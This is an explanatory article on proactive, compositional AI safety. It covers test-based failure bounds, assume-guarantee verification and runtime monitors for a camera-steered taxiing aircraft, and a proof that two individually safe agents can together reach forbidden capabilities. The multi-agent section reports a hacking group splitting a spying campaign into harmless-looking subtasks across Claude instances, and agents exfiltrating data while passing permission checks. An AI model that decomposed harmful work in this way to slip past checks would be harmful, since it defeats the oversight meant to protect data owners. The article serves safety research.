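# Compositional approaches to proactive AI safety: preventing harm before deployment by building from checked parts

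## What it means to prevent AI harm in advance by building from checked parts

AI safety is the field of research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, a broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). Proactive AI safety tries to find and prevent those harms before anyone deploys a system. In a compositional approach, engineers check each part of a system separately to establish what it will do and under which conditions, then try to derive the safety of the whole from those results.

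A charity might use an AI agent to thank its donors. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, in this case one that looks up a donor's record in the charity's database and one that sends email. A filter scans each outgoing email and blocks any that contains a bank account number. The model, the two tools and the filter are components, parts that somebody can specify and check separately. A component's interface is everything that passes between it and the rest of the system. The model's interface includes the donor's record, the finished draft and, less obviously, any notes that the agent carries over from one donor to the next.

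The charity wants no donor's details to reach another donor. This is a system-level property, meaning that it describes the behaviour of the whole system. No single component can secure it, because the database tool never handles the email and the email tool has no information about whose gift the message describes. A system can be safe without being free of all risk. Safety engineers mostly use "safe" to mean free from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, as Fearnley and Habli explain in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025). What counts as acceptable depends on the use.

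To get from components to the property, engineers write contracts. A contract is a pair of statements about a component: what it assumes of its surroundings, and what it guarantees if they hold. The database tool assumes a valid donor number and guarantees to return that donor's record and nothing else. The model assumes that it receives one record and guarantees a draft that mentions no other donor. The email tool assumes that the address comes from the same record and guarantees delivery to that address alone. Laid end to end, these contracts seem to give the charity what it wants. (They do not quite, as a married couple will show further on.)

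### Before release and after it

The charity's staff are practising proactive safety if they discover a leak while testing the agent on invented donors and repair it. Repairing it because a donor has complained would be reactive safety, which means correcting a system after a harm or fault appears in use. Proactive safety covers three rather different activities.

People can foresee harms, sometimes before there is any system to examine. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, recommends scenario analysis, probabilistic risk assessment and structured ways of pooling expert judgement. People working in nuclear safety and flight control have long used such methods, but AI developers had not widely adopted them by 2025. At the charity, somebody might ask what happens when two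 donors have the same name. This produces a list of possible problems, but no evidence yet on whether the agent handles them correctly.

Testing before release supplies some of that evidence. Testers run the agent, look at what comes out, and repair what they find.

Designers can also make a harm impossible. The charity could give the agent a database account that opens only the current donor's record, so that a confused model could not fetch another donor's record through that account. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank removing hazards among the most effective approaches to safety, and backup and protection systems among the least effective and most costly. Added protection can itself do damage. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and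 stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Good design also depends less on foresight. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

Other writers use the word "proactive" differently. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, treats proactive safety as a trait of the agent, which should prevent harm to people, data or property before and during its work. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, use the word for a thorough way of handling failures already found in use. Their example is a driving system involved in a fatal crash with a parked fire truck in 2023 and a crash with a parked school bus in 2025. They infer that the maker had patched only the fire truck case, and argue that it should have repaired the whole class of failures around stopped public service vehicles.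 By their formulas, clearing 1,000 undiscovered failures that appear at random takes about 7,500 rounds of repair if each is fixed singly, even if every patch works. If the failures fall into ten equal classes and are repaired a class at a time, it takes about 59 rounds, even if a repair succeeds only half the time. This saving depends on the failures falling into a few classes, each with a common cause. The procedure is still reactive, since it starts from a failure in use.

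Song and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. There are also reasonable arguments for leaving some correction until after release.

### What a clean trial allows anyone to claim

Suppose the charity's trial ends without a leak. Its staff might tell the trustees "we saw no failure", which would be true even if nobody had looked. If they say "the agent passed its tests", they also imply that somebody chose the inputs and the pass mark. "Failures will be rare in use" is a prediction, and it should come with a rate and a description of the inputs the agent will meet. "Failure is impossible" covers every input the assumptions allow, including those nobody tried. People easily confuse these claims in conversation. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems*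 (2007) puts explicit claims first among its principles, on the ground that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

A run of passed tests puts an upper bound on an agent's failure rate. If the agent fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the bound is close to 3/*n*. No failures in 10,000 independent tests therefore gives a bound of about 3 in 10,000, because an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to keep the same rule in mind when they read of complication rates of zero.

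Three in 10,000 is not very reassuring for a busy system, since a charity that sends 50,000 emails a year could expect up to 15 leaks at that rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many tests must be run for a clean result to be good evidence. If a failure would occur in 1% of tests, 299 tests keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. If it would occur once in 10,000 tests, the same standard requires nearly 30,000 tests, and a run of 10,000 would miss the failure 37% of the time. The largest of the eight published test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so such suites can be quite informative about common harms but are far too small for rare ones.

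The upper bound also assumes that the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a model that handles one variant will tend to handle the others. Under a standard correction, which Kaur treats as a rough approximation, 10,000 prompts in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group count as only about 2,900 independent prompts. The upper bound then rises to about 1 in 1,000. Running each prompt only once can also miss failures, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 100 runs of the same prompt at the same settings exposed failures in every model, including some that a single run would usually have missed.

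Most important, the bound holds only for inputs like those in the tests. Kaur notes that without an argument linking test inputs to real ones, a clean result puts no upper limit on failures in use. The prompts in two well-known test suites were about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. Those queries were mostly ordinary, so the gap does not show that the suites misrepresent attackers. But a charity that tests its agent on polite, tidy donor records learns little about how the agent will handle a record into which someone has pasted instructions for it.

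More testing cannot show that failure is impossible. That requires an argument about how the system works, such as the one about the restricted database account, or formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification (a precise statement of acceptable behaviour). Song and colleagues call formal verification a complete guarantee given specified assumptions. In the charity's case, the assumptions include that the database software enforces its permissions and that no colleague has left a copy of the donor list where the agent can read it.

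Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also distinguish evidence that a system may have no faults at all, such as proofs and careful searches for bugs, from evidence that its failure rate is below some number. The strength of either kind is itself uncertain, and they complain that nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Still, testing alone cannot establish the strictest levels of reliability. Some aircraft equipment has to fail less than once in a billion hours, and by the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Simulation on many computers shortens the wait, but then the accuracy of the simulator is in doubt.

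### From safe parts to a safe whole

Even the charity's small agent is too large to test exhaustively. Suppose that twelve features of the system, such as the state of the donor's record or of the mail server, can each take ten values. Together they make a trillion combinations, which would take about 32 years to test at a thousand per second. Checking each feature separately takes 120 tests. Real systems have far more combinations, because a language model accepts free text.

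Contracts also help when a part changes. When the charity's supplier replaces the model, the 10,000 clean tests no longer describe the system in use. If the safety argument is based on contracts, the charity can check whether the new model meets the old model's contract and, if it does, keep the rest of the argument unchanged. This is much of the appeal of building from checked parts. Song and colleagues include "compositional verification approaches" among their research priorities, meaning methods for building systems from smaller verified components, in chains that begin with the hardware. They also concede that, with the models and methods of 2025, formal techniques could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

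All of this depends on one question. When does the safety of the parts imply the safety of the whole?

Many safety engineers would say that checking each component is not often enough to make the whole system safe. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson wrote in *Engineering a Safer World* that "safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in the 2014 blog post *System safety engineering*). Dulac and colleagues, including Leveson, point out that components can cause accidents by interacting unsafely even when each one is working. For example, suppose a married couple, Anna and Ben, both give to the charity and share an email address. The database tool returns Anna's record, the model writes only about Anna, and the email tool delivers to the address in that record. Ben then reads about a gift that Anna had meant to keep secret. Every component met its contract, but the safety argument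 relied on an unstated assumption that each address belongs to one donor, which no component guaranteed.

Song and colleagues describe a case where the surroundings change instead. A car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which may not behave as humans do.

Failure rates need similar care. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider testing whether an agent could carry out a dangerous four-stage task. Testers start the agent ten times at each stage, and it fails all forty times. They want to show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task in use is at most 1 in 100. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at single stages (185 with a computer-assisted bound). If the agent keeps its progress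 after a failure, they support it for only 10 such attempts. The test results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the stages are connected.

The same work shows why we can't just multiply averages. If two stages each succeed once in 100 trials when tested separately, they would both succeed once in 10,000 trials if they were independent, but once in 100 if the same hidden condition decided both. The charity would make this mistake if it multiplied the model's leak rate by the filter's miss rate, because both components tend to go wrong on the same badly formatted records.

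Another difficulty is that different people check different parts. Developers of large models usually assess the model apart from any particular use, while traditional safety engineers assess a system in the place where it will work. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the developers' approach "upstream" safety. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that upstream checks can do little against misuse. A phishing email reads like any other email, and the harmful content is on a linked page that the model never receives, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that many safety measures belong elsewhere but argues that some make sense inside the model. That seems right, so the charity has a developer's evidence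 about its largest component and must work out how much that evidence shows about its own system.

In some systems, the safety of the whole can be inferred from the safety of its parts. Dulac and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control to its designers, who deliberately divided the airspace into sectors that do not interact except through tightly limited exchanges, chiefly the handover of an aircraft, and kept enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct mistakes. A handover is a narrow interface that people can describe completely, whereas a language model's interface is ordinary text, which can carry almost anything, from a donor's address to a stranger's instructions.

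## An aircraft steered by a neural network: deriving what one part must guarantee

In an aircraft that taxis by camera, a neural network takes in the camera's images and sends the steering just two numbers. The images vary with the light, the weather and the state of the tarmac, so nobody can describe them completely. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) splits such a system at the narrow interface between the network and the steering, and calculates what everything on the camera's side would have to guarantee.

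The case study is an experimental Boeing system with four components. A camera (the sensor) photographs the taxiway. A perception network, TaxiNet, uses the photograph to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, in metres, and the angle between its nose and the line, in degrees. The controller uses these estimates to command the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The fourth component is the aircraft's dynamics, a mathematical model of how it moves after each command. The camera then takes another photograph from the new position, and the loop repeats.

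The system-level property, P, is that the aircraft is never more than 8 metres from the centre line and never points more than 35 degrees away from it.

Engineers can check the controller and the dynamics with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. TaxiNet is much harder to check because it has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Even a complete analysis of the network would leave out the camera and the weather, for which nobody has an exact model.

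### Splitting the proof in two

Păsăreanu and colleagues group the components into a steering side, M₁ (controller and dynamics), and a perception side, M₂ (camera and network). They write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies P. If M needs no assumption, "true" stands in A's place. The assume-guarantee rule is then:

⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩

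The sign ‖ means that the two sides run together. In words, if the steering keeps the aircraft on the taxiway whenever the estimates satisfy A, and the perception side's estimates always satisfy A, then the aircraft stays on the taxiway. The charity's contracts worked the same way. It is hard to find an A that suits both sides. No real network will satisfy an A that requires every estimate to be correct, but if A requires too little, the steering will fail even when the network satisfies it.

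The method began with a white paper, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), which started from what could be proved about the network. Their example was a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The braking system's contract is easy to write: if the network outputs "red", the car stops in time. For the network, they proposed grouping training images that share a label into clusters, then proving that the network gives the same label to every possible image within a certain distance of a cluster's centre. They had already tried this on a collision-avoidance network for drones, which takes five numbers as input instead of an image, and proved 177 such regions safe. In 52 of them, the proof ruled out only particular wrong answers.

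A proof of this kind covers only the regions, so the car would still need a guard to catch images that fall outside them. It was also unclear how to infer a property of the whole car from a collection of regions. The 2023 work instead starts from P and the steering, and derives what the network has to do.

### The weakest assumption, worked by hand

The weakest assumption is the one that the perception side satisfies exactly when the whole system satisfies P. It rules out all and only the network behaviours that would make the system violate P.

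Suppose that an aircraft can be at position −1 (left of the line), 0 (on the line) or +1 (right of it), and that at 2 or more either way it has left the taxiway. The network reports one of the three positions. The controller steers one step against the report, so it goes left on a reading of +1, right on a reading of −1 and straight on a reading of 0. The new position is therefore the true position minus the reading:

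| True position | Reading −1 | Reading 0 | Reading +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 (off) |
| 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | +2 (off) | +1 | 0 |

At +1, a reading of 0 is wrong but harmless, because the aircraft goes straight and stays at +1. A reading of −1 makes the controller turn right, and the aircraft rolls off the taxiway. The same holds in mirror image at −1, and at 0 no single reading can take the aircraft off the taxiway. So the weakest assumption is that the network never reports −1 at position +1 or +1 at position −1. This assumption allows four of the six possible mistakes.

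It would even allow a network that output 0 for every photograph, since in this model an aircraft that goes straight never drifts. That network would be useless for following the line, but P doesn't require the aircraft to do so.

Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this reasoning by adapting an algorithm from 2002 for ordinary software. On the small example, it works like this:

1. *Compose the steering with the error states.* The program lists every state that the controller and aircraft can reach together under any sequence of readings, however wrong, and marks −2 and +2 as errors. It hides signals that do not cross the interface, such as the order to turn right.
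2. *Propagate the errors backwards.* Once the controller has received −1 at position +1, the turn follows and no later reading can prevent it. The program therefore marks that in-between state as an error too. It works back in this way until it comes to a reading, because a better network could have given a different one.
3. *Determinise.* After the hiding, the same sequence of visible signals may lead to several different states. The program merges these into one, and if any of them is an error, it treats the merged state as an error.
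4. *Complete.* Some sequences never occur, such as a jump from −1 straight to +1. The program sends them to a harmless extra state, so that the assumption does not restrict them.
5. *Remove the error state*, along with every transition into it. The sequences that remain make up the assumption.

### What the algorithm found for TaxiNet

The real case adds the aircraft's heading, which can be straight, left or right. The model still moves in discrete steps, and components that affect each other continuously need a different kind of contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues first confirmed that the steering satisfies P when every estimate is correct, which separates faults in the controller from faults in perception. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and derived the assumption.

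With the taxiway divided into three bands, the model of the steering has 99 states and the assumption on the estimates has 7. With 101 bands, which give the network 303 possible outputs, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The calculation for 101 bands took 82 seconds on a laptop. In both versions the assumption is small enough for an onboard computer to follow, and a person can also read the three-band one.

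The algorithm also produces rules for single images. One covers an aircraft that is in the right-hand band and pointing right. Three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable in this case: "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". The first two are wrong, but all three make the controller turn the aircraft left, as it should. A normal accuracy test would count the first two as errors. The industrial partner has used such rules to help write requirements for its network. Engineers usually find this difficult because they train networks from examples, not from a specification.

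To see how TaxiNet compares, the researchers ran it on 11,108 labelled images from the partner. It placed the aircraft correctly in 96% of images from the centre band. It also reported "centre" for 68% of images from the left band and 40% of those from the right, but the published error rates include no case of left mistaken for right. By the standard of the small example, then, its mistakes about position are harmless. Its mistakes about heading are more serious:

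| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

An aircraft in the right-hand band and pointing right has to turn left at once. If errors in position and heading are independent, as the researchers' model supposes, these rates produce a left turn only 74% of the time. So on this coarse model, the data show that TaxiNet violates the assumption, rather than merely leaving it unproved.

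### Trying to prove the missing premise

Even if a better network satisfied the assumption on every test image, the proof would be incomplete, because ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ is a claim about every image the camera could produce. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to check this claim formally.

Other researchers have replaced the camera with a second neural network, which they can analyse. They train it to draw what the camera would see from a given position, then join it to the perception network and verify the combination, which takes a few numbers as input instead of thousands of pixels. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a taxiing network of this kind with four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two for variation between images.

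In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built an image generator whose inputs control physical quantities such as lighting. In earlier generators, the inputs that varied the image had no physical meaning, so a proof covering a range of them did not correspond to any particular range of conditions. For aircraft taxiing, they measured only how well the generated images matched simulated camera frames of 8 by 16 pixels. Their generator matched the frames better than the earlier ones did with as few as 50,000 parameters, while the earlier ones had 232,000 and 2.76 million.

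They carried out full verification on a different problem, a car that must brake before an obstacle. Using an earlier group's grayscale image generator, they divided the starting conditions into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 of them safe, and found a failing run in each of the other 3,464. The previous best method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The work took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

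This is real progress on the mathematics, but the guarantee holds only for the generated images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal result connects these to a real camera. Instead of assuming that the network satisfies A, the argument now assumes, also without proof, that the generator can produce every image the camera might see.

### A monitor in place of a proof

Păsăreanu and colleagues instead use a runtime monitor to enforce the assumption. The monitor sits between the network and the controller and checks each estimate against A. If an estimate would break A, the monitor aborts before the controller can act on it. The safety argument then depends on the model of the steering, the starting position and whether aborting is safe, but no longer on how good the network is or on the weather. A model checker confirmed that the modelled aircraft with the monitor never violates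 P.

The weakest assumption in the small example depends on the aircraft's true position, but the monitor receives only estimates (if the true position were available, the aircraft would not need the network). The algorithm therefore has to derive a second assumption from the estimates alone, which is always at least as strict as the first.

In the small example, the monitor must be stricter when the aircraft's starting position is uncertain. If the aircraft certainly starts at 0, the monitor can track its position exactly by subtracting each reading in turn, so it doesn't need to be any stricter. If the aircraft might start at 0 or +1, the monitor must block a first reading of −1, because that reading is harmless from 0 but disastrous from +1. If the aircraft might start at any of the three positions, the monitor must block both −1 and +1. It would then stop an aircraft at +1 even if the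 network had correctly reported +1. In some systems, no assumption about the estimates alone is enough to ensure safety, and the monitor would have to block everything.

The TaxiNet model avoids this problem because its aircraft always starts on the centre line pointing straight ahead, and each order moves it by an exact amount. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach, so the monitor in effect tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning. If real aircraft moved that predictably, they could taxi without a camera. On a real taxiway, wind and slipping tyres would gradually make the position it tracks wrong. Engineers could add this uncertainty to the model's dynamics, but the monitor would then have to block more estimates.

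Păsăreanu and colleagues plotted the probability that the monitor would fire for two versions of the network. It tends towards 1 for both as the aircraft taxis for longer, but rises much more slowly for the more accurate version. The error rates in their appendix imply a chance of about 8% by the second reading and 49% by the tenth. Because this monitor effectively has access to the aircraft's position, it fires only when the next move would break P, so these are also the chances that an unmonitored aircraft would have failed. They are far too high for a real aircraft, partly because the model is so coarse that each sideways move takes the aircraft across a third of the taxiway.

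### What the aircraft does when the monitor fires

Once the model enters the monitor's abort state, it never leaves, and the model checker counts that state as safe because nothing more happens there. A real aircraft would keep rolling while it brakes. Stopping is a reasonable fallback on a taxiway, unlike in flight, but the monitor tends to fire when the aircraft is near an edge or pointing away from the line. At 5 metres per second, the taxi speed in the benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues use, an aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared rolls another 6.25 metres. If it is pointing 35 degrees off the line, it moves 3.6 metres sideways, almost half the distance that P allows. The model would have to include the stopping distance before anyone could call the abort safe.

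A gentler response is to take another photograph. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, a companion study of the same aircraft, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested a guard that checks the network's internal activity for patterns previously associated with large errors. One such pattern appeared in 755 of 5,554 test images, and the network's error exceeded one metre or 5 degrees in all of them. When the guard rejects an image, the system tries again, up to ten times in the version they modelled, and then aborts. They suggest that the system could also slow down or alert an operator.

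The guard rejected 18% of the images. On the rest, TaxiNet's accuracy rose modestly, from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position (with five bands instead of three). If rejections were independent, ten in a row would happen about 3 times in 100 million, so the model almost never aborts. But fog or a dirty lens would spoil all ten photographs, and those are the conditions in which an operator would most want the aircraft to stop.

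The system could also switch to more cautious behaviour without stopping. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) recommends this for robots that work around people. When the robot's inferences about those people become unreliable, it would fall back on a stricter safety filter that does not use those inferences.

### Proving a probability instead

The methods so far try to show that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway. If the network sometimes makes dangerous mistakes, it may be more useful to calculate how often the aircraft will do so. In the companion study, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of measured error rates, so that the model checker could compute the probability of failure. Checking 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. When they also accounted for uncertainty in the error rates, they could check no more than four steps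 in two hours.

They also had to assume that the test images were representative and that conditions stayed the same. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) sorted the TaxiNet images by brightness and found that the network estimated heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones.

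They therefore divide a journey into scenarios, each with one lighting condition and a fixed number of steps (20 for the aircraft). For each scenario they compute a list *b*, which gives the probability of failure from each starting state, and a table *T*, which gives the probability of going from each starting state to each possible end state without failing. Two scenarios in a row have the failure list *b*₁ + *T*₁*b*₂, because the aircraft either fails in the first or survives it and fails in the second from wherever it ends up. Engineers need to compute these lists and tables only once and can then combine them for any journey.

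For an aircraft that is at least 90% likely to start on the line and pointing straight, the worst-case chance of failure is 3% over two bright scenarios and 55% over two dark ones. Pooling all the images, as the earlier study did, gives 31%, which is too high for bright conditions and too low for dark ones.

Watson and colleagues also apply assume-guarantee reasoning over time, to journeys made up of scenarios whose order isn't known in advance. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that every scenario preserves, so that each scenario guarantees at its end what the next assumes at its start. If each scenario fails with probability at most ε under that condition, then the probability of failure over *k* scenarios, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. They proved this for bright scenarios with ε = 0.01, which bounds the risk over ten scenarios at just under 10%. For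 any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they report ε = 0.306, which bounds the risk at 52% over two scenarios and 84% over five.

A bound of 84% is too weak to serve as a safety guarantee, but it does give the designers a reason not to operate this aircraft in the dark. The same method gave clearer results for a simulated race car. Starting from a good position, the car had a worst-case failure probability of 34% over four left turns, 7% over four right turns and zero on straight track of any length. Watson and colleagues warn that their models are too abstract for the exact figures to be taken literally. The method also treats lighting as either bright or dark, so it doesn't cover dusk. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses changing conditions by weakening the guarantee when data from a new environment suggest that the old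 error rates no longer apply.

The most recent version, Scarbro and Mangal's *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), brings back the monitor. It uses a range for each of the network's error rates, wide enough to allow for the limited number of test images. A "shield" keeps track of all the beliefs about the aircraft's position that are consistent with those ranges and the readings so far. It permits an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under all of these beliefs. For the taxiing model, Scarbro and Mangal prove that if the true error rates lie within the ranges, the aircraft stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least β to the power *H*. With β at 0.95, the highest value they tried, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%.

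In 200 simulated taxis of 20 steps each, at the setting with the fewest failures, 25.5% of the aircraft failed, 21.5% got stuck because the shield had blocked every possible action, and 53% finished safely. Scarbro and Mangal compared this with a simpler shield that uses only the latest reading, under which 8.5% failed and the other 91.5% got stuck. If a stuck aircraft can safely stop and wait for a tug, the simpler shield is much safer, although none of its aircraft completed the taxi.

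## A proof that two safe agents can be unsafe together

Engineers could check the two sides of the aircraft separately because only two numbers pass from the camera's side to the steering. Companies usually connect AI agents much more loosely, letting them share files, tools and messages. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can each be safe alone and still be unsafe together. The proof is short and correct, but several of the paper's other theorems are false.

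### Abilities, rules and reach

Spera describes a system by its capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a customer's profile. Rules determine which capabilities make others available. Each rule has a set of prerequisites and a set of results, and a system with all the prerequisites gains all the results. Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph. An arrow in an ordinary graph runs from one point to another, but an arrow in a hypergraph can start from several points at once, which here are a rule's prerequisites.

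The closure of a set of abilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything a system can reach if it starts with *A*. Computing it means starting with *A*, applying every rule whose prerequisites are all present, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears.

Spera's example is a travel agent that starts with the abilities to understand a customer's request and read the customer's profile. Understanding the request makes flight search, hotel search and visa checks available. The two searches and the profile let the agent find the best price. It can then book a hotel, but it also needs visa clearance to book a flight. After five rounds, the agent has all twelve abilities in the example. The last is a discounted package, which requires a flight, a hotel and insurance.

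A computer can do this quickly by keeping a count of the prerequisites each rule still lacks and applying the rule when its count falls to zero. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the rule list.

Given a set *F* of forbidden abilities, a set *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains nothing from *F*. Every subset of a safe set is also safe, because starting with fewer abilities never lets a system reach more. The union of two safe sets, however, can be unsafe.

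### The proof

Take three abilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, of which only *f* is forbidden. There is one rule: *u*₁ and *u*₂ together make *f* available.

- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, which is safe.
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, which is safe.
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

Suppose a charity has one agent that can read donors' private records but can't contact anyone outside, and another that can email outsiders but can't open the records. The charity wants to make it impossible for its agents to send a private record to an outsider. Neither agent can do this alone, but the pair can once they are allowed to exchange messages, even if neither malfunctions. No test of either agent alone would reveal the problem. *ChainCaps* describes the same gap among the tools of a single agent, which can read a confidential document, summarise it and send the summary to an outside address while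 passing every permission check.

Attackers can exploit such gaps. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used its model Claude in a spying campaign. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, one instance of Claude split the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which other instances carried out.

Testing agents in pairs would also miss some unsafe combinations. If a rule has three prerequisites and three agents hold one each, every pair is safe but all three together are not. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) looks for such three-way failures in agents, as well as the two-way failures that the next section covers.

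### Why single prerequisites cause no trouble

Now suppose that every rule has just one prerequisite. Anything that two agents reach together lies at the end of a chain of single steps, and the chain leads back to one starting ability. One of the agents had that ability, so it could have followed the whole chain alone. In symbols:

cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*)

Without joint prerequisites, two safe agents always make a safe pair, because if neither closure contains anything forbidden, their union doesn't either. This argument fails when there is a joint prerequisite, because the chain branches when traced back and can end at one ability from each agent.

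Spera's conclusion here is right because, with single prerequisites, the closure of the union includes nothing beyond the two separate closures. The reason Spera gives is that the closure of the union always includes both separate closures, but this is also true of joint rules, so it can't explain why the two cases differ.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) translates the framework into Datalog, a simple logical language for querying databases. The theorem becomes the single rule "if *p*₁ and *p*₂, then *q*". A joint rule is dangerous only if it leads to something forbidden, directly or through other rules, and if safe agents can together hold all its prerequisites. Spera's claim that any system with joint rules will have this problem is therefore too strong. For example, most of the travel agent's joint rules only stop it from booking things too early.

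### A telephone company's agents

A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), applies the theorem to customer service at a telephone company. Spera defines twelve abilities and six rules, and forbids two of the abilities: changing a customer's payment details and exporting account data in bulk. Spera computes that the billing, service and payments agents are each safe alone, and presents billing and payments as an unsafe pair.

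Under the paper's rules, though, each of the three agents can reach the bulk export on its own. Each can classify a caller's request and look up the customer. Classifying the request makes billing history readable, and doing both makes payment details readable. Billing history and payment details together then lead to the export. A few lines of code to compute closures would have exposed the mistake.

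The same rules do contain a genuine example. An agent that can only classify requests is safe, and so is one that can only look up customers, but together they can reach the export.

This example is awkward because nearly any useful customer service agent needs both abilities. The fault is more likely in the rule that leads to the export, since it is hard to see why reading one customer's bill and payment method should let an agent export everybody's accounts. If that rule is wrong, all three agents were safe from the start. If the list instead leaves out a real rule, the calculation can classify a dangerous combination as safe. The theorem covers only what follows from a list of rules, so somebody still has to make sure the list is correct.

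Spera proposes learning the rules from logs, and calculates that about 6,600 sessions would be enough for twelve abilities and rules with up to two prerequisites, with 5% error and 95% confidence. But Spera's formula, (*n*²ᵏ + ln(1/δ))/ε, gives about 415,000 for these values (*n* = 12, *k* = 2, δ = ε = 0.05). Logs also cannot reveal a dangerous combination that nobody has made yet.

### How common joint dependencies are

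To find out whether real tasks have joint prerequisites, Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks, 500 from ToolBench and 400 from TaskBench. Of these, 42.6% had at least one (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was about 47% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. The interval accounts only for sampling error within these benchmarks, so it may not hold for the agents that companies run.

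The figure shows that the structure in the theorem is common. It doesn't measure how often safety failures occur, because Spera named no forbidden abilities for these tasks. A joint dependency can be harmless, such as needing both a date and a destination to search for flights.

Spera also compared three planners on the 383 records with joint dependencies, counting a violation whenever a planner took a step before all of that step's prerequisites were present. One planner followed a fixed sequence of steps, one used an ordinary graph and one used the hypergraph. In ToolBench sessions with noticeable delays between branches, the fixed sequence produced violations in 38.2% of cases, the ordinary graph in 21.4% and the hypergraph in none.

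The hypergraph planner could not have produced any violations, because it applies a rule only when every prerequisite is present, and Spera used the same hypergraph to decide what counted as a violation. Spera says that the zero count follows from a proof, so the result confirms that the program works as designed, but it doesn't show that the extracted rules match what the tools need. The published interval for the fixed sequence, 33.4% to 43.1%, is too narrow, because it is about what 383 sessions would give, and at most 280 had the necessary delays.

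In the Datalog paper, Spera describes the 900 records as sessions of the telephone company's agents, and each planning error as two safe sets that together reach something forbidden. Neither description fits the original study, in which a planning error was a step taken too soon.

Spera works for Minerva CQ, and a footnote to *Safety is Non-Compositional* mentions a provisional patent on the methods. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the claims about their usefulness carefully, but it doesn't affect the three-ability proof, which readers can quickly check themselves. The closure calculation is much older than the paper, and Spera traces its logic to a 1976 result by van Emden and Kowalski.

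### Theorems that fail

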